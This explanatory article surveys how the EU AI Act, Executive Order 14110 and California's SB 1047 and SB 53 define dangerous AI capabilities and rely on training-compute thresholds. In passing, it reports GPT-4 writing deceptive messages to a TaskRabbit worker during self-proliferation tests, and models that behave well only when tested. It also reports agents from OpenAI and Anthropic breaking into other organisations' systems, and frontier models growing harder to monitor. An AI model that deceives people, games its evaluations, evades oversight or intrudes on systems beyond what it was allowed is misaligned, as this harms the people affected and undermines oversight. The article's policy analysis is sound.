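# Dangerous capabilities in law: high-impact capabilities, systemic risk, hazardous capabilities and compute thresholds

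## Dangerous capabilities and why laws count training compute

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm or help somebody cause it, such as guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon. AI laboratories test for such capabilities by experiment, and since 2023 lawmakers have tried to define them in law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities". SB 1047, a California bill, at first used the term "hazardous capability". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and several states have since passed laws of their own. The US and British governments also test some new models before release. Although the amount of computation used to train a model is not itself a capability, it wholly or partly determines whether many of these rules apply.

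### What laboratories meant by the term

Two papers set out what AI laboratories mean by dangerous capabilities. One is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It distinguishes whether a model is able to cause extreme harm from whether it has a propensity to do so. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social or political disruption. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it does not behave as its makers intended.

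"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: offensive hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness (for instance, telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (escaping onto other computers and earning the money to keep running there). Some of these are hard to write into a statute because they are also useful, such as long-range planning, which customers pay for.

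To evaluate a model for a dangerous capability, testers give it a task that stands in for part of a harm and see how far it gets. Google DeepMind's example was a game called Make-me-say, in which the model has to steer a conversation until an unsuspecting person says a word that the testers chose beforehand. The game is a harmless way to measure manipulation. ARC Evals, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During those tests, it had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

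Good testers try to elicit a model's full abilities by varying the prompts, fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on suitable examples) and running it with and without outside tools. Without these steps, a failed task is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when a prompt led it to reason step by step. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test.

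*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed regulating "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Foundation models learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks. The paper uses "could" because many of the precautions it proposes come before anyone knows what the model can do. Its definition excludes narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, because the maker of such a system knows what it is for, so more targeted rules can deal with it.

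### Four possible triggers

If a law governs training as well as release, developers need to be able to tell before training starts whether it applies. Test results come too late for that, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to predict them. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Some researchers think these jumps are an artefact of how testers score the skill. A law that covers only models with dangerous capabilities is also circular, because somebody has to assess a model to find out whether the duty to assess it applies.

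Legislators can also base a duty on the harm a model causes or might cause, the size of the company behind it, or the computation used to train it.

Harm is the oldest legal trigger, and ordinary liability law uses it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Newsom convened after the SB 1047 veto, recommends this trigger for incident reporting because it lets regulators learn of dangers that nobody listed in advance. But it applies only after harm has occurred, which is too late in the worst cases. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate exactly those harms for which a remedy afterwards is not enough. A statute can instead require developers to guard against a specified future harm, but then somebody has to predict which models might cause it.

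A company's size is easy to check, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to American banking law, which puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under heavier supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies rather than models, because the frontier moves so fast that any fixed model threshold soon covers ordinary models from small firms, and because new training methods keep changing what "the model" is. The California working group was warier of this approach. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), it cautioned that criteria such as headcount could overlook important developers, and thought training compute might be the "most attractive option".

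Anderljung and colleagues had already tentatively suggested that option in 2023, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. They described it as one of several possibilities, none fully satisfying.

### Counting FLOP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at 312 trillion FLOP per second.

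For a language model, a standard estimate needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about 2, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4.

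We can compare the training compute of two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, with the two most important legal thresholds: 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and 10^26 FLOP, the American figure.

| Parameters | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 360% | 36% |
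| 70 billion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% | 6.3% |

The larger model is over the European threshold of 10^25 but well under the American threshold of 10^26, and the smaller model is under both. With this amount of data, a developer would cross the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but they think the details matter little while the largest training runs grow about fourfold every year.

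### The first American definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave the United States its first legal definition of a model with dangerous capabilities, which it called a "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition (Federal Register, 2023), such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful across many contexts. It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the national economy or to public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. All three closely match examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but the order leaves out that paper's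 fourth example, personalised disinformation. A model with such dangerous capabilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to try to stop users from accessing them.

On its own, this wording has the circularity that Anderljung and colleagues described, so the order added numerical thresholds. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and, until then, applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which brought in specialised systems far smaller than a general chatbot. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so changing the number format would not have taken a model out of scope.

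Companies above the line had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), how they protected them, and what their safety tests had found. Crossing 10^26 did not make a model unlawful. Neither model in the table would have come near the general line. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 10^26 figure continued in state law, where it became disputed in 2026.

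### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They think the most important feature of training compute is that it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, though they grant that this is perhaps also its most disputed feature. Compute is also a single number that a developer can calculate cheaply. It is available before training begins, because companies plan multimillion-dollar runs in detail. Outsiders can check it too, because a cloud company that rents out the chips knows how heavily a customer used them without seeing the model or its data.

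Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could lower a model's score on a particular test while losing little of value, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Because compute rises with cost, a high threshold leaves out most small firms and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming what they call a rather optimistic price.

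They acknowledge that the link between compute and danger is looser. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, and the last also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. Models above it should be examined more closely, and the results, mainly from capability tests, should determine which safeguards they need. EU law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the risks it creates, but the user count does not determine what those risks are.

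*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" and limits its role more sharply. In its scheme, compute triggers scrutiny and a few precautions, such as better security, but should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Capability thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards or pause. Ideally, these decisions would rest on a direct limit on the probability and severity of harm. American aviation guidance, for instance, allows a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on such a limit. The two papers share an author and an institute, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Both found that Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act used compute largely in the way they recommend.

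### What a compute count leaves out

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so over time models below a fixed compute threshold can match the capabilities it was meant to catch. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models improve, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. Sara Hooker, one of the paper's many co-authors, later called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

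Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies a related tool, limits on access to computing power. It compares the compute needed for harmful campaigns with the compute used for everyday work such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures. Limits tight enough to stop the small harmful systems would also disrupt much of the everyday work. Heim and Koessler add that falling chip prices bring more small developers over any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, so it is debatable whether an update should raise or lower the threshold.

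Reuse of existing models is a second gap. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or fine-tune someone else's model, typically for less than 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that is equivalent to training with between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The model would perform like one above the European threshold, and at the top of the range like one above the American threshold, though its counted training compute would barely increase.

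They nevertheless advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added little compute. That reason is weaker now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through rewards, has grown in importance relative to the main run. Only a law that counts training beyond the main run can include this stage.

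Training compute does not include inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can do better without further training by producing many answers and keeping the best, or by reasoning for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging non-statutory code and found that none of them addresses inference. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. Ansari reports no experiment behind this hundredfold difference, so the example illustrates the effect of inference but is little evidence of its size.

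The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, offers a partial answer. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out that for any fixed amount of inference, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. If that holds, training compute remains a fair way to rank models, but a poor guide to what a given model can do when someone uses a lot of compute to run it. Ansari, too, would keep the thresholds as a pre-screen, and would add monitoring and enforcement at the point where companies run models for their users.

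## The EU AI Act: high-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many kinds of AI. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must have a copyright policy, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. Heavier duties apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Classification depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models, and in practice mostly on its training compute. The legal test does not name any particular dangerous capability.

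### How a model enters the class

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

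Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and calls for an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust over time.

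When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results (including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks), and the numbers of business and individual users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission can therefore designate a capable or very widely used model even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

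A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The guidelines explain how the Commission applies these rules, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

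The guidelines allow an error of 30% in the estimate of training compute. They count all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, including reinforcement learning after the main run. They also count the generation of private synthetic data, so a developer that produces 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. In distillation, they exclude the compute used to train the larger parent model, so a distilled model can stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

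When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model should exceptionally stay out of the class, for example because benchmark results or forecasts put it well behind the frontier. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. This avoids the circularity Anderljung and colleagues described, because the provider must examine its model even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

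Article 55 sets out those heavier duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and attack. Open-source models in this class are not exempt. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

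### A relative standard and a fixed threshold

Whether a model has "high-impact" capabilities depends on how it compares with other models, whereas the laboratories' idea of a dangerous capability is absolute. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen keeps that ability after competitors overtake it, but it may no longer match the most advanced models and so may no longer count as high-impact. The Commission accepts this consequence, stating in its guidelines that the level of high-impact capabilities will change over time and does not refer to any fixed set of abilities.

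Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a "moving target problem" in which a model can lose its classification because newer ones appear, even though its risks and uses have not changed. They add that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced. The problem is smaller for models above 10^25 FLOP, because their training compute never falls and the presumption continues to apply. It matters more for a new model that crosses the threshold but ranks well behind the leaders, since its provider can use that rank to argue against classification.

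The fixed threshold has the opposite fault, because it covers more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption and consider criteria based on capabilities.

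Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing on the timetable, notes that the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. But the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 in April 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since. Raising the threshold would fit the definition in Article 3(64) better, but it would also release some models from the presumption even though they are no less dangerous than before.

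### Is systemic risk a separate requirement?

Hacker and colleagues argue that a model qualifies for classification only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. If capabilities alone were enough, they reason, the class would include a frontier model that poses no such risk, perhaps because its guardrails are nearly perfect.

The wording of Article 51(1) counts against this reading, because a model belongs to the class if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, and the first concerns only capabilities. Recital 111 also treats high-impact capabilities as enough for classification. The best support for the reading is Article 52(2), which lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk even though it meets the capability condition. That provision would have little purpose if high-impact capabilities were always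 enough.

The articles are most consistent if the absence of systemic risk is a defence, meaning that the Commission does not have to prove the risk but the provider can try to disprove it. The timing rules support this reading, because when the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. Under the guidelines, the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, which rules out the guardrails example. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards in the same way.

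The word "specific" in Article 3(65) is also ambiguous. If it means a kind of risk that only the most advanced models pose, hardly anything qualifies, since older models can also help with cyberattacks. If it covers any risk from abilities that advanced models share with others, such as writing text, large-scale discrimination might qualify. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading but conclude that an intermediate one prevails, under which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Under that reading, a severe risk that old and new models pose equally would not be systemic.

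This also makes designation awkward. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, such as a huge number of users. The provider must then assess "systemic risks", which by definition come from high-impact capabilities, even though the model may not have those capabilities.

### Small models and modified models

These duties apply only to general-purpose models. Under the July 2025 guidelines, the indicator that a model is general-purpose is that it both used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the formula in the previous section, such a model reaches that figure after about 17 trillion tokens. The indicator has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose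 even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can still count.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier table, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

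The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large. Fine-tuning with far less compute can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, so someone could make an open model much more dangerous while staying far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could depart from this indicator in such a case, but in practice the original provider bears most of the responsibility.

### The case of ESM3

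ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, may be dangerous without being general-purpose. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They describe these ratings as subjective and did no experiments to check them, so the paper is more useful for understanding the law than for assessing the biological danger.

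The paper gives ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the European threshold but ten times the threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. ESM3 does not generate human language, images or video, and the guidelines give models of physical systems as an example of what is out of scope.

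Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Their quickest remedy is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model. The Commission could broaden its reading by changing its guidelines, without new legislation. Recital 98 supports the broader reading because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general. But all of ESM3's tasks lie within protein science, so it is doubtful that they amount to a "wide range". The Act's reference to biological sequences does not settle this, since a general-purpose model might also work with them. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a specialised model directly.

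The paper assigns the compute figure to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, because the standard formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version with the 771 billion training tokens that the paper reports. If so, the open version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, is below even the 10^23 indicator.

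### How the Code of Practice brings back the laboratory list

The Act leaves most of the detail about particular dangers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including those that a model makes possible for less skilled people
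- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The chapter also lists 14 model capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk. The list includes close counterparts to most of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023.

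| Shevlane and colleagues | Code of Practice |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Acquiring weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapon capabilities |
| Deception and persuasion | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Political strategy | No separate entry |
| Long-range planning | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising |
| Building other AI systems | Automating AI research and development |
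| Situational awareness | Self-reasoning, including knowing when it is under evaluation |
| Self-proliferation | Self-replication and self-improvement |

The Code adds other capabilities, such as evading human oversight, controlling physical systems, using tools and processing several kinds of media. The last two are ordinary product features, but including them matters less than it would in a statute, because having a listed capability does not by itself trigger any duty.

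For each of the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must describe the safeguards each tier requires, estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This resembles Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use compute to decide which models to examine and capabilities to decide what to do about them. But each company sets its own tiers, so two companies could respond differently to the same ability.

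Hacker and colleagues criticise the list of four risks for mostly leaving out risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination at scale. The Code tells signatories to consider these risks when they look for further systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give them much attention.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show compliance in some other way. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may face more requests for information.

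### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and order a model recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The responsible unit had only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while the Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

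The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of models with systemic risk, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers got additional questions about Article 55.

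By October the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

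Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. The guidelines partly support this, because they treat a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service that it supplies to others. They also start a model's life cycle at its main training run, which supports applying the Act to an incident during testing if the company later releases the model. A model that is never released and has no such internal use is much harder to bring under the Act.

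In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing the news outlet Rapporteur). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The rules support much of this criticism. A provider estimates its own compute, chooses its own risk tiers and judges whether its own risks are acceptable. The Code requires independent external evaluators unless a company searches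 for qualified ones and finds none. The Commission could provide the missing check by using its power to evaluate models itself, and the organisations urge it to move on from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

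## California: from hazardous capability to critical harm, and the dispute over 10^26 FLOP

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about three months after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The bill used the order's figure of 10^26 operations but imposed much heavier duties. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the means to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The Legislature passed the bill in August after repeated amendments, which changed the legal test from what a model can do to the harm it might cause.

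### How the definitions in SB 1047 changed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its version of 8 April, defined a hazardous capability as a covered model's capability to be used to enable any of these harms, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
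- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would break the Penal Code if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or modified the model to demonstrate it. The bill already used the term "critical harm", but only as a label for the harms on this list.

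Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. One way to do so was to show that the model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than a model that clearly lacked such capabilities or already had a determination. A developer that made the determination certified its reasoning, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and avoided most of the other duties. A developer that could not make it had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down fully, follow a written safety protocol, and test the model after training to see whether it then qualified.

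The determination required developers to show that a model not yet built would lack hazardous capabilities. They could not show this by comparison with earlier models if the new model was meant to outperform them all, so the determination was of little use to frontier developers until training was over.

By 5 June the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Developers no longer had to consider it, and those that wanted it needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, which did not mean full or practical certainty. The clause on autonomous crime now covered only model conduct that caused bodily harm, theft or property damage and would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary mental state.

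The June version also changed which models the bill covered. In April, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if it used enough that the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test allowed for better algorithms. In June the Legislature deleted that test and required a covered model to use both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute at average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, a training run would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that number would have risen as chips became cheaper.

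The California Assembly's committee analysis *SB 1047* then proposed to eliminate the limited duty exemption, require outside audits from 2028 and let the state update the definition of a covered model from 2027. In August Wiener accepted further amendments, partly to address criticism from Anthropic. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its remaining work to another state agency and a Board of Frontier Models. They replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard familiar to courts from negligence law. They also largely prevented the Attorney General from seeking civil penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

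| | 8 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Hazardous capability | Critical harm |
| Exemption from the main duties | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption | None |
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | As in June, but an agency could change the compute figure from 2027 |
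| Fine-tuned version of someone else's model | Always a derivative | A new model above 25% of the original compute | A new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

### What changes when a law names a harm

The final text defined a critical harm as any of the listed harms that a covered model caused or materially enabled. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen but refuses to, and its developer watches for attempts to get around the refusals. Under the April text, this model would have had a hazardous capability, because the definition depended on what the model could do when skilled people used it. The developer could still have released the model with adequate safeguards, but could not have claimed the exemption.

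Under the final text, a court would instead have asked whether the release created an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a mass-casualty attack. The refusals, the monitoring and any evidence that an ordinary person could find the same information elsewhere would have counted in the developer's favour. But this judgment is harder to make in advance, because the risk also depends on outside conditions that testers can't demonstrate in a laboratory.

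Developers who must prevent a harm still have to test for dangerous capabilities, since they cannot judge the risk otherwise. But if a law requires them to report incidents and defines those incidents by the harm caused, they may have nothing to report until somebody is hurt. The final text of SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested.

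### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the follow-up bill, quotes another passage of the veto message, in which Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

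Wiener replied that the bill had an empirical basis and that, without it, the public would depend on unenforceable voluntary commitments. Newsom was right that size is an incomplete guide to risk. The protein model ESM3, for example, was trained with about a hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. But that is a reason for a law to cover small dangerous models as well as large ones, and the veto left both uncovered.

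### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The law mainly requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks, without prescribing how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy.

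The July 2025 draft still defined "dangerous capability" separately. The definition covered expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, and evading the control of the developer or user. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, later amendments merged this definition into "catastrophic risk". That term now means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with one of those weapons, evading control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a listed crime. Helping a person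 carry out a cyberattack, which the July draft covered, no longer counts.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish a short report on each new release and tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 therefore keeps the laboratories' idea of a dangerous capability but lets each company set its own thresholds, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

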